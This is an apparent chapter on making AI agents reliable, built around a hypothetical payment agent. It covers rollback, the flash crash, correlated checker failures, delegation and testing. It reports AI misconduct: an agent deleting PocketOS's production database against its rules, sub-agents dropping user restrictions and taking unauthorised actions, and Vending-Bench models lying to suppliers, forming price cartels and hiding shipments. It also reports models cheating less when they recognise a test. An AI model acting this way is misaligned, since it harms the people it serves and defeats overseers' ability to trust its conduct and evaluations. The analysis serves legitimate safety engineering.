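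A change can be reversed exactly only if there is a full record of the earlier state and authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Even then, restoring a saved copy can destroy later work. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and then added a second edit, as a colleague might. Restoring the original file erased the second edit in all eight cases. Software that removed only the agent's edit kept the later one when the two were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

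An action is easier to undo before it takes effect. With staged changes, the agent prepares its actions and the software applies them later. The payment agent could build a batch overnight for the bank to release at nine, and until then the company could cancel any payment for free. Staging helps only if a person or program examines the batch before its release.

Delayed deletion hides data immediately but keeps it for a fixed period, such as 48 hours. It adds little overhead and needs no decision from the agent, but somebody has to notice the deletion before the period ends. It also does not protect data that the agent overwrites.

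A backup covers both cases, as long as the agent's login cannot reach it. The company still loses whatever changed after the last copy. If it backs up the ledger at midnight and the agent destroys the ledger at 4 a.m., the company must rebuild the payments made in between from the bank's records.

Some actions need a compensating action, a later action that makes up for the first. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces this idea to the saga, a database technique that splits a long job into smaller steps and pairs each with an operation that undoes its effects. Engineers know an ordinary program's steps in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it runs, so the software has to work out which operation undoes each step and what information that operation needs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions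 beforehand as fully, partly or not at all compensable, and requiring explicit authorisation for those that are not compensable at all.

The compensating action for a double payment is a refund, but the supplier has to agree to it, and the company is without the money until it arrives. No action can make someone forget an email they have read or recover money that a fraudster has withdrawn. The company can replace a leaked password, but it can't undo what someone has already done with it.

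### Approving a command after a trial run

Programming agents mostly change files, which software can restore. Caper, a system from the October 2026 study by Wu and colleagues whose tests of hidden effects appear earlier, uses this to run a command before a judge model decides whether to allow it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's working environment, then runs the command there with no internet access. It records changed files, attempted connections and any passwords the command read, and gives the judge a short report. If the judge approves the command, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the command was rejected.

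Of 682 programming tasks from the SABER benchmark, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 19.7% with no approval step. Among six existing systems, Claude Code's auto mode had the lowest rate, at 14.8%. The sandbox added about half a second to each approved command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one.

The results also suggest that agents should not be responsible for undoing their own mistakes. YoloFS, an existing system, shows the agent its changes after each command and lets it reverse them. On 102 tasks where a tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, the agent reversed changes in 66, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. When both systems ran inside Claude Code, 35.3% of tasks ended in harm with YoloFS and 6.9% with Caper. The agent also completed more tasks safely with Caper, 40.2% compared with 22.5%.

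Rollback can undo only changes inside the test environment, so Caper cuts off the internet during the trial. A malicious program could also behave well during the trial and do its damage later, and neither benchmark included an attacker who tried this.

### PocketOS and similar deletions

On 24 April 2026, the programming agent Cursor, using Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software runs bookings for car rental firms. The database was on servers run by Railway, a hosting company. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he wrote before anyone had recovered the data. Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

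Both accounts agree on the central events. The agent found an access token, which works like a password for software, in a file on the user's computer. It used the token to send Railway a single command, and Railway's system immediately deleted the storage volume that held the database.

The nine-second timing and the description of what led to the command both come from Crane. He says the agent was working in a test environment, hit a problem with its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a volume. When he asked why, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but the model wrote the explanation after the deletion, and it may not reflect what led to the action.

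Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token and the backups. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but the setup process did not make the choice clear. Crane also believed that the command had destroyed every recent backup, leaving only a copy from three months earlier. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and Railway kept separate copies elsewhere for disaster recovery.

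Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both sides confirmed the data was recovered, which took about 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in contact with Crane. By then, more than a day had passed, and Crane had spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild bookings from payment records and emails.

| Step | Evidence | Control that would have stopped it |
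|---|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete a volume to fix a login problem | Crane's account | A gate that holds deletions for a person |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | Both agree that it found a stored token | Keeping tokens where the agent cannot read them |
| The token allowed it to delete production data | Both agree | A token limited to the task |
| The deletion took effect immediately | Both agree | Delayed deletion |
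| The customer's backups became unavailable | Both agree, but not on whether they were lost | Backups under a separate login |
| Recovery took more than a day | Both confirm the recovery | A tested recovery procedure that the customer can start |

Crane says that both Cursor's instructions and his own project's rules already prohibited the agent from taking destructive actions unasked. He also cites an earlier case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message but then ran more commands.

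Railway already delayed deletions, but only those made through its website. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume deleted 11 days before the PocketOS incident, an employee explained that the 48-hour recovery window did not apply to deletions through the API. After the incident, Railway (2026) extended the window to the API, and it now delays deleting backups too.

Other reports describe similar losses. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. An agent with access to a production server reportedly erased a television show's finished season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged deletion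 by Claude Code. At that speed, more than 450 files a second, someone who stopped the agent after ten seconds would still have lost over 4,500 files.

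## Automated systems acting on one another

The Cursor agent sent Railway a command to delete PocketOS's storage volume. Railway's automated system accepted the access token and carried out the command. A support worker who received the same request by phone would probably have asked why PocketOS, a booking company, wanted to delete its booking records.

Two systems can also produce a bad result together even when each works as designed. Suppose the payment agent holds the printer paper invoice because two cartons are missing. The supplier's billing program treats any invoice unpaid after a day as lost, so it issues a replacement with a new number. The last two cartons arrive, and the next night the agent pays both invoices. It checks its list of paid invoices but misses the duplicate because the numbers differ. A clerk at either company might have noticed that both invoices were for the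 same 40 cartons, but no clerk checked them.

That mistake came from two programs reacting to each other. Systems can also go wrong together because they share a weakness, or because one relies on another's error.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of programs reacting to each other is a stock market crash that lasted about half an hour. The US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, gave the official account in a joint report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length and adds further analysis.

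Prices had been volatile all day, and there were fewer buyers than usual. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company's program kept its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast the sale went.

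The 9% rule sets the program's sales target for each minute at 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute. This is sensible if high volume means that many people want to buy, but volume also rises when trading programs sell the same contracts back and forth. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the target for the next is 1,800. If other programs then resell contracts to each other and push the volume to 40,000, the target rises to 3,600, even though no new buyer has appeared.

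High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very quickly and hold little at a time, absorbed some of the early selling. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The sell program sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

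At that moment the exchange's software automatically stopped E-mini trading for five seconds because standing sell orders were about to push the price down by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent, in one cascade. Traders could still add, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then reopened trading with an auction, and the price steadied and began to recover.

Many individual shares kept falling. Some investors had left stop-loss orders, instructions to sell once a price drops to a set level. The falling prices triggered these orders when hardly anyone was buying. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2.40 levels. A broker taking such orders by phone would surely have queried them. By 3.08 most prices were back to normal. Unlike Knight Capital's faulty software two years later,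 the fund company's program did what its users had set it to do.

### The dispute over the cause

Kirilenko and colleagues examined E-mini trades, account by account, for the day of the crash and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell, while slower market makers changed theirs. This is evidence against a malfunction in the fast programs, but it does not show that they were harmless, because a strategy that works on a normal day can deepen a fall on a bad one. The two groups' combined net position never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

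Researchers also disagree about the fund company's sale. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the program never placed orders that would execute immediately against waiting buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were of that kind. They suggested that the usual trading link between the E-mini and an investment fund tracking the same index had broken down. Another group found abnormal trading patterns hours before the sale began. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, over large orders he placed that day and meant to cancel.

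The work of Kirilenko and colleagues is not fully independent of the official report, because the regulators drew on an early version of the work and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry found the regulators' explanation unconvincing. Even a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010), wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". It is therefore unsafe to blame a single program, though there is good evidence that the market had too little capacity to absorb the sale.

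### Pausing a whole market

Later that month, the SEC told Congress that it was working with the exchanges on a way to pause trading in any stock whose price moved too far. The first version, introduced in June 2010, stopped trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Its replacement blocks trades outside a moving price band and pauses trading only if the price stays at the edge of the band.

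Market-wide pauses already existed, but the fall on 6 May was too small to trigger them. Under rules in force since 2013, a 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close normally stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% limit stopped trading four times in March 2020.

A pause in trading gives people time to notice what is happening and stops the programs from reacting to each other's trades. It has to cover every market where the programs trade. Chilton describes how, in 2010, trouble in one market led traders to move to others, which spread the disruption within minutes.

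No exchange connects the payment agent to a supplier's billing program, so neither company can pause both systems. The payment agent's owner can limit its own side. For example, the software could hold an invoice for a clerk if the two systems have exchanged more than five messages about it, or if a supplier sends a second invoice for the same order. The second rule would have caught the replacement invoice for the printer paper.

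### Agents that fail together

Suppose the company has three AI checkers review every payment and blocks it if any of them flags it. If each checker misses 10% of bad payments and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of bad payments get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they always miss the same payments, 10% get through, the same as with one checker. With 730 bad payments a year, that means 73 get through instead of, on average, fewer than one.

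Real checkers fall somewhere in between, and one experiment shows how far from independent they can be. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, gave pairs of agents simulated retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit, and scored the results with ordinary code. In one set of 6,000 tasks, both agents were copies of the same small Mistral model, and the second worked from the first one's output. The first failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. In 90% of the tasks where at least one agent failed, both did.

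Some of that overlap could come from the first agent passing on its mistakes, so the researchers also had three agents work without seeing each other's output. Two copies of the model still failed together on about 84% of the tasks where either failed. If two checkers that each miss 10% of bad payments overlapped that much, both would miss about 9% of them, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

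Using a different model for the second agent reduces the overlap in failures but does not make them independent. In the two-agent test, replacing the second copy with another company's model lowered the overlap from 90% to 79%. A different model from the same company did about as well, after adjustment for its higher failure rate. The models were small and failed often, so the overlap could be quite different for stronger models on easier tasks.

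Larger models also fail together, partly because some problems are hard for all of them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition maths problems. All 67 models got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong. A statistical model based on how often each pair of models failed together predicted that all would fail on 2.3%. The measured rate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, but no vote among these models could have answered any of those problems correctly.

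Comparing checkers two at a time can therefore be misleading. Suppose three checkers each miss 100 out of 1,000 bad payments, and any two of them miss 20 of the same ones. Those 20 could be the same for every pair, so that all three checkers miss them. Or each pair could share a different 20, so that there is no payment all three miss. To find out, the company has to run all its checkers on the same bad payments and count the ones that all of them miss.

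Greater accuracy is also unlikely to solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the more accurate two models are, the more often they give the same answer when both are wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

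A common example of this problem is a judge model that shares the agent's blind spots. A check that uses different information, such as the warehouse's carton count, may therefore help more than another model.

### Errors passed along a chain

Suppose the company splits the payment work among three agents. The first reads the delivery note, "38 ctns, 2 to follow", and reports "delivery confirmed". The second compares that report with the invoice and recommends payment in full, and the third pays. The second and third agents reasoned correctly from what they received, but the first agent's report had left out the two missing cartons.

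Pan and colleagues explain that the damage depends on how the agents are connected. In a chain, each summary can drop something important. If every agent reports to one coordinator, the coordinator's mistake can affect them all. Agents that all talk to each other can settle on a shared false belief. They also argue that a stage adds little if it only reprocesses the previous stage's output. Passing along the original delivery note with the summary would at least give later agents a chance to notice the problem.

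Bhardwaj and colleagues' results suggest that an agent's failure rate depends heavily on the input it gets from the agent before it. As the second agent, the Mistral model failed on 37.2% of tasks when the first agent was another copy of itself. It failed on 5.9% when the first agent was Grok 4.5, which failed on only 1.7%. The Mistral model was doing the same kinds of task in both cases, so most of the improvement probably came from better input.

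Agents can lose a restriction as they pass work to one another, just as they can lose a fact. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 600 simulated office tasks. In one, a user asks the agents to check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch for approval, but says that nothing may go out until the user approves it. The agents still have the tool for sending payments. Nobody attacks the system or plants instructions, so any violation comes from the agents' own attempts to finish the work.

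The researchers compared a single agent, groups of equal agents, and hierarchies in which supervisors divide the work. The table gives averages over five models.

| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Group of equals | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| One level of supervisors | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Two levels | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Three levels | 19.8% | 98.6% |

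Hierarchies finished more of the work but broke the user's restrictions more often. Adding a third level raised the violation rate by 8.1 percentage points but barely increased the number of completed tasks. Deeper hierarchies did not lose restrictions more often, but they had more agents that could act after a restriction was lost. More than 70% of the losses happened at the first handoff. Deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and tool calls, so the effect of depth alone is unclear. The number of agents was probably not the main cause, because groups of eight agents of equal rank rarely broke a restriction.

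Combining a strong model with a much smaller, cheaper one was riskier than using either alone. Agents took an unauthorised action on 1.0% of tasks in hierarchies made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol, and on about 9% in those made up entirely of GPT-5.4 Nano. When Sol led and Nano did the work, the rate was 24.9%. Sol often left out the restriction when it divided up a task, but it seldom took the forbidden action as a worker. Testing each model separately would not have revealed the higher risk of combining them.

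Xu and colleagues also describe a July 2026 incident in which a user asked Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to clean up one project folder, and a second agent working under Codex deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the deletion and attributed it to an agent that had full access to the user's files, which the request had not authorised.

These studies show how errors spread in simulations but do not measure how often they spread in companies. Pan and colleagues say that estimating that rate would require records of deployed systems that link each failure to the handoffs and checks before it, and such records do not yet exist.

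### How one machine gives authority to another

An agent that receives a request from another agent must be able to check whose authority is behind it. *EAIR* (2026) describes a test in which an employee's assistant can read only the public staff directory but can send questions to a specialist agent that can read complete personnel records. If the employee's identity is not sent with the question, the specialist agent cannot determine that the employee has no right to most of the answer.

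*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) sets out several requirements for passing authority safely. The authority must be traceable to a person who granted it, and it can only become narrower at each step. A stolen credential must be useless, and the owner must be able to revoke the authority. The token in the PocketOS case worked for whoever found it and allowed far more than the task needed.

Limits on spending need a running total as well. If the payment agent has £10,000 to spend and gives each of two helpers a £6,000 limit, both can stay within their limits and still spend £12,000 between them. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a system that carries budgets and permissions from one agent to the next and checks each request against everything already done in the session. The checks took a fraction of a millisecond, but agents' success rate on ordinary tasks in a prompt-injection benchmark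 fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

Xu and colleagues compared two places to keep the permissions. In both designs, a separate AI agent turns the user's request into a rule for each tool. The rule sets what the tool may be used on and whether it is allowed now, only after approval, or never. In the first design, software keeps these rules away from the working agents and checks every tool call against them. In the second, each agent passes the rules to the next and may tighten but not loosen them.

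Checking against the original rules reduced violations for every model and blocked at most 3.5% of the calls the tasks required. Passing the rules from agent to agent eliminated violations but blocked up to 54.5% of required calls, because agents could not foresee what later agents would need and made the rules too strict. Checking against the original rules still requires a person to approve some actions. In the main tests, software approved all of those requests automatically, but nobody would be there to consider them overnight.

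### Signed spending mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also checks each purchase against what a person originally authorised, but it has to work between companies that have no reason to trust each other's agents. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, covers both purchases that a person approves directly and purchases made when no person is present.

Suppose an office manager wants an agent to buy 40 cartons of printer paper from one of three suppliers for no more than £1,200. Before leaving for the day, the manager sees these limits on a trusted screen, which must not be run by a language model, and signs them. This creates two "open mandates", one for what the agent may buy and one for how it may pay. Both are tied to the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.

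When the agent finds a suitable offer, the merchant sends it a signed description of the sale. The agent signs "closed mandates" for that sale. These contain a hash, which is a short code computed from the merchant's description. If anyone changed the price or the goods, the hash would no longer match. The agent then presents the closed mandates with the manager's open ones.

The merchant's software can check that the signatures are valid, that the agent is the one named, and that the sale matches the merchant's offer and meets every limit the manager set. The company that holds the payment details makes similar checks before releasing them. All these checks must run in ordinary code, even if the merchant uses an AI agent to talk to customers.

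According to AP2's documentation, merchants also need to know whether an agent's request reflects what the user wants. A signature shows this only to the extent that the limits express what the user wants. If the manager forgot to specify the paper size, an order for 40 cartons of the wrong size would pass every check. A poor offer that the agent chose because of an instruction planted on a web page would also pass, provided it came from an approved supplier and cost no more than £1,200.

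The agent could also try to use the same open mandates for two purchases. The specification forbids it to present them again unless the first attempt was rejected, but a merchant that sees only its own sale may be unable to detect another. The company that releases the payment details is better placed to catch the reuse, if it records which mandates it has accepted.

In a dispute, the signed mandates and receipts can show what each party agreed to. The specification does not settle who must pay for a mistake or how long anyone has to keep the records. It also does not cover how one shopping agent could pass a mandate to another, so it does not yet address the long chains of delegation in which Xu and colleagues found the most violations.

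AP2 is still changing. In April 2026 Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, and announced the version that supports purchases with no person present. *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026) gives the example of buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale. The Alliance plans to draw on both AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a related system from Mastercard. Its page on this work, *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* (FIDO Alliance, 2026), describes the two systems as a foundation for further evaluation and development, so the eventual standard may differ from AP2 version 0.2.

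The protocol is designed for buying from a merchant, whereas the payment agent settles invoices after delivery, but the company could still use the same approach. A finance manager could sign the list of approved accounts and the daily caps, and the bank could refuse any payment outside them, even if the agent and the company's own gate had both failed. That would cover R1 and R2, but the bank still could not tell whether the last two cartons had arrived.

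## Testing before release

Before the payment agent sends real money, the company needs evidence that the model, gates, limits and recovery procedure work together. It can test them in stages, starting where a mistake harms nobody and ending with a small share of real payments.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

According to Pan and colleagues, a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. "99.9% reliable" means little until the company has defined what the remaining 0.1% includes.

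A wrong payment is a failure, but the company must also decide how to count a good invoice held until morning, or a correct payment made before the agent checked the delivery note. Pan and colleagues would count that payment as a failure because the process was unacceptable, even though the result was right. Some of these mistakes cost the company more than others, so each needs its own limit, perhaps one wrong payment in 100,000 and one needless hold in 200. If the company sets the limits after seeing the results, it may be tempted to choose ones the agent already meets.

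The envelope might cover invoices in English or Danish for up to £20,000, from suppliers with at least one earlier order, in batches of up to 2,000. It should also name the versions of the model, instructions and tools. An invoice in Polish falls outside this envelope, so the software should hold it no matter how well the tests go.

### Replaying past cases and simulating new ones

The company can start by giving the agent last year's invoices, about 730,000 of them, and comparing its decisions with the ones people made. This replay is inexpensive and quickly reveals common misreadings. The test software has to hide everything that arrived after the original decision, because an agent that can see the payment in the ledger can copy the answer. The old decisions also contain errors that nobody noticed, so a disagreement doesn't always mean the agent is wrong.

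A replay uses old records, so if the agent asks a supplier for a missing document that no clerk ever requested, it gets no reply. In a simulation, software stands in for the bank and the suppliers and can reply. A simulation could have exposed the double payment for the printer paper, but only if its designers had thought to include a supplier that reissues unpaid invoices. In that case, the supplier's billing program had replaced an invoice that the agent had put on hold.

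In a guest post for VentureBeat, the engineers Kumar and Singh say they run every code change through 100 simulated scenarios, including system outages and contradictory information. They also ask staff who know the business to try to trick the agent. One of their agents had moved a board meeting because it took "let's push this if we need to" as an instruction.

### Injecting faults

Testers can also cause failures deliberately, a practice called fault injection. They might delay the bank's reply, deliver a request twice, freeze the ledger or crash the gate halfway through the night. They check that the system detects the fault, limits the damage and recovers without paying anyone twice. Pan and colleagues cite experiments with faults in an agent's web traffic, which showed that reliability depended on the software around the model as well as the model.

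Fault injection saves a lot of time when a dangerous condition is rare. In the earlier example of lost replies, about five payments a night succeeded without the agent receiving the bank's confirmation. The company would have to wait about 60 nights to observe 300 such cases, but testers could create that many in an afternoon. If the agent paid nobody twice in those tests, the company could be 95% confident that the agent pays twice after fewer than 1% of lost replies. At five lost replies a night, that means at most one double payment every 20 nights on average.

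The conversion is only as accurate as the figure of five a night. Fault injection shows how the system responds to a fault but not how often faults will occur, and testers can inject only the faults they think of.

### Running on live invoices

In shadow mode, the agent decides what to do with tonight's invoices while people make the payments. The data is current, so this can reveal changes since last year, such as a supplier's new invoice layout. Kumar and Singh call the process painful and slow. If the agent and the clerks disagree about 1% of 2,000 invoices, somebody has to examine 20 cases a night. Comparing their decisions also won't reveal mistakes that both make.

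In shadow mode, the agent's decisions have no consequences. The ledger contains the clerks' payments rather than the agent's, so a fault that builds on the agent's own earlier payments will not appear. The agent also never has to handle a lost reply from the bank.

The company can then let the agent pay a random 1% of invoices, or 20 a night, while clerks handle the rest. The sample should be random because the agent may do well with the easiest suppliers and still fail with others. The low volume limits the damage, but it also makes rare errors slow to appear. An agent that gets one payment in 1,000 wrong would make a mistake only about once every 50 nights. Some problems may appear only at full volume, such as two copies of the agent competing for room under the same daily cap. If the results are good, the company can raise the share, though it must decide separately how much human review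 to remove at each step.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the agent fails on each payment with probability *p*, and failures are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* payments is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would produce a clean test less often than that:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

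The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the company therefore needs about 300,000 payments without a failure, or 150 full nights. If one payment fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*. A company that decides in advance to tolerate one failure needs about 474,000 payments, or 237 nights. At 20 payments a night, the test with no failures would take 41 years.

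A good agent can also fail the test through bad luck. If its true error rate is one in a million, ten times better than the target, it still has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 300,000 payments.

A payment counts as clean only if somebody has confirmed it was right. At one minute each, checking 300,000 payments would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one clerk's working time. Replaying old invoices avoids the 150-night wait, but somebody still has to know the right answer for each, and the result applies to last year's mix of suppliers.

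The calculation also assumes that trials are independent. Fifty invoices with the same layout from one supplier may be worth little more than one trial. Pan and colleagues found similar clustering in records of self-driving cars tested on California roads between 2017 and 2019. The number of times Waymo's cars left autonomous mode varied about twice as much from month to month as it would have if the events were independent. After allowing for this, the researchers could no longer distinguish an apparent improvement from no change.

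### Why testing cannot prove very high reliability

Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a catastrophic error. Ten thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years to fly that many hours.

To show that a system has a very low failure rate, engineers cannot simply write several versions of its program, test each to a modest standard and multiply their failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993) explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the versions would have to fail independently, and that confirming this at such low failure rates takes as much testing as measuring the reliability of the whole system.

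Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if every failure rate seems equally plausible before the test, a system that has run for some period without failing has only an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. After 150 clean nights, the company could give the next 150 only a 50% chance of being clean. To give them a 99% chance, it would need 99 times as many clean nights, or about 40 years of them.

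A company can be more optimistic if it has other reasons to expect few failures, such as a mathematical proof or long experience with a similar system, but most of its confidence then comes from those reasons rather than the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered several such sources of evidence and concluded that none could support the highest reliability targets.

Both papers are about how much reliability engineers can demonstrate, but a system may be more reliable than anyone can prove. A fault with no other known case in over 28 million flight hours caused the sudden dives on Qantas Flight 72. A practical test programme would probably not have found it, and engineers know how rare it is only because airlines flew the aircraft for so many hours.

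The company should therefore avoid relying on the model where it needs the most reliability. The gate for R1 is a few lines of code that engineers can examine in full, so the company doesn't need 300,000 clean payments to trust it. R3, the rule that the goods must have arrived, still depends on a model reading delivery notes, and testing is almost the only way the company can find out how reliably the model does this.

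### When the model, prompt or tools change

Test results apply to the exact system the company tested. Pan and colleagues recommend recording every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retesting the parts it could affect. A new daily cap affects only the check for R2, whereas a new model could change every decision the agent makes. If the developer replaces its model every few months, the company may never finish 150 nights on one version.

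After a change, the company can still use earlier results to identify which invoices were hard and run the new version on those first. But the old version made the 300,000 clean payments, and adding the new version's payments to that total assumes that both versions fail equally often. Changes can also come from outside, for instance when the bank alters its payment service, so the company has to keep watching for them after release.

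### Tests that simulate a year of work

Most tests of agents are short, so they can miss problems that build up over months. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, some go out of business, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

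The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. The next table shows each score alongside the conduct that Andon Labs found in the models' emails, notes and reasoning and described in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Some of that conduct occurred in a version of the test in which models compete at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
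| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected price-fixing but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 took the prices it had paid, cut them by about a fifth and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, which could affect its later decisions. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had invented the number on purpose.

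None of this lowers a model's score, because under the test's instructions only the final balance counts. A profitable lie therefore raises the score. A company that looked only at the balance would rank GPT-6 Sol second and have no warning about its conduct.

The results also show why a new model needs its own tests. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

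Each average comes from only five or six runs. Even if a model never went bankrupt in six runs, its true chance of bankruptcy could be as high as 39%. (With so few trials, the exact formula is more accurate than 3/*n*.)

Agents have also run real shops. In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop in San Francisco in an experiment called Project Vend, according to IntuitionLabs. Futurism describes a trial in a newspaper's offices, where one agent ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. The kiosk's agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. Newer models do far better in simulation, but that does not show how they would manage a shop with real customers.

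Long tests can also show how an agent recovers from a setback that a shorter test might not reach. In a 141-hour Minecraft test, GPT-6 Astra got further than any other AI system. An explosion then destroyed its stored equipment, and for several hours it did almost nothing except farm potatoes, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*.

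### When a model recognises the test

A simulation is less informative if the model behaves differently because it recognizes the test. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2. The model recalled details from the benchmark's paper and treated a supplier's closure as a trap. It placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices.

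Recognising a test can also make a model look better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task they could complete by cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work on one task.

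Anthropic's audit suggests that the problem extends beyond that task. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked recognition of a test to a specific choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises the company for not estimating how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. The payment agent could therefore do better or worse on real invoices than in a simulation. Shadow mode and a small release reduce this uncertainty because they use real invoices, although a model may still mistake a real situation for a test.

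### Waymo's safety record and freeway suspension

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has driven enough miles to measure fairly rare failures. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to Waymo, they were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes instead of the about 1,020 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% less frequent.

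Waymo did this analysis itself, but used public crash reports and published the data so others could repeat the work. The human figure includes an upward adjustment because people do not report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag inflated, which need no such adjustment in Waymo's comparison, were also 82% less frequent.

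A growing fleet can have more crashes even as its crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per million miles was falling.

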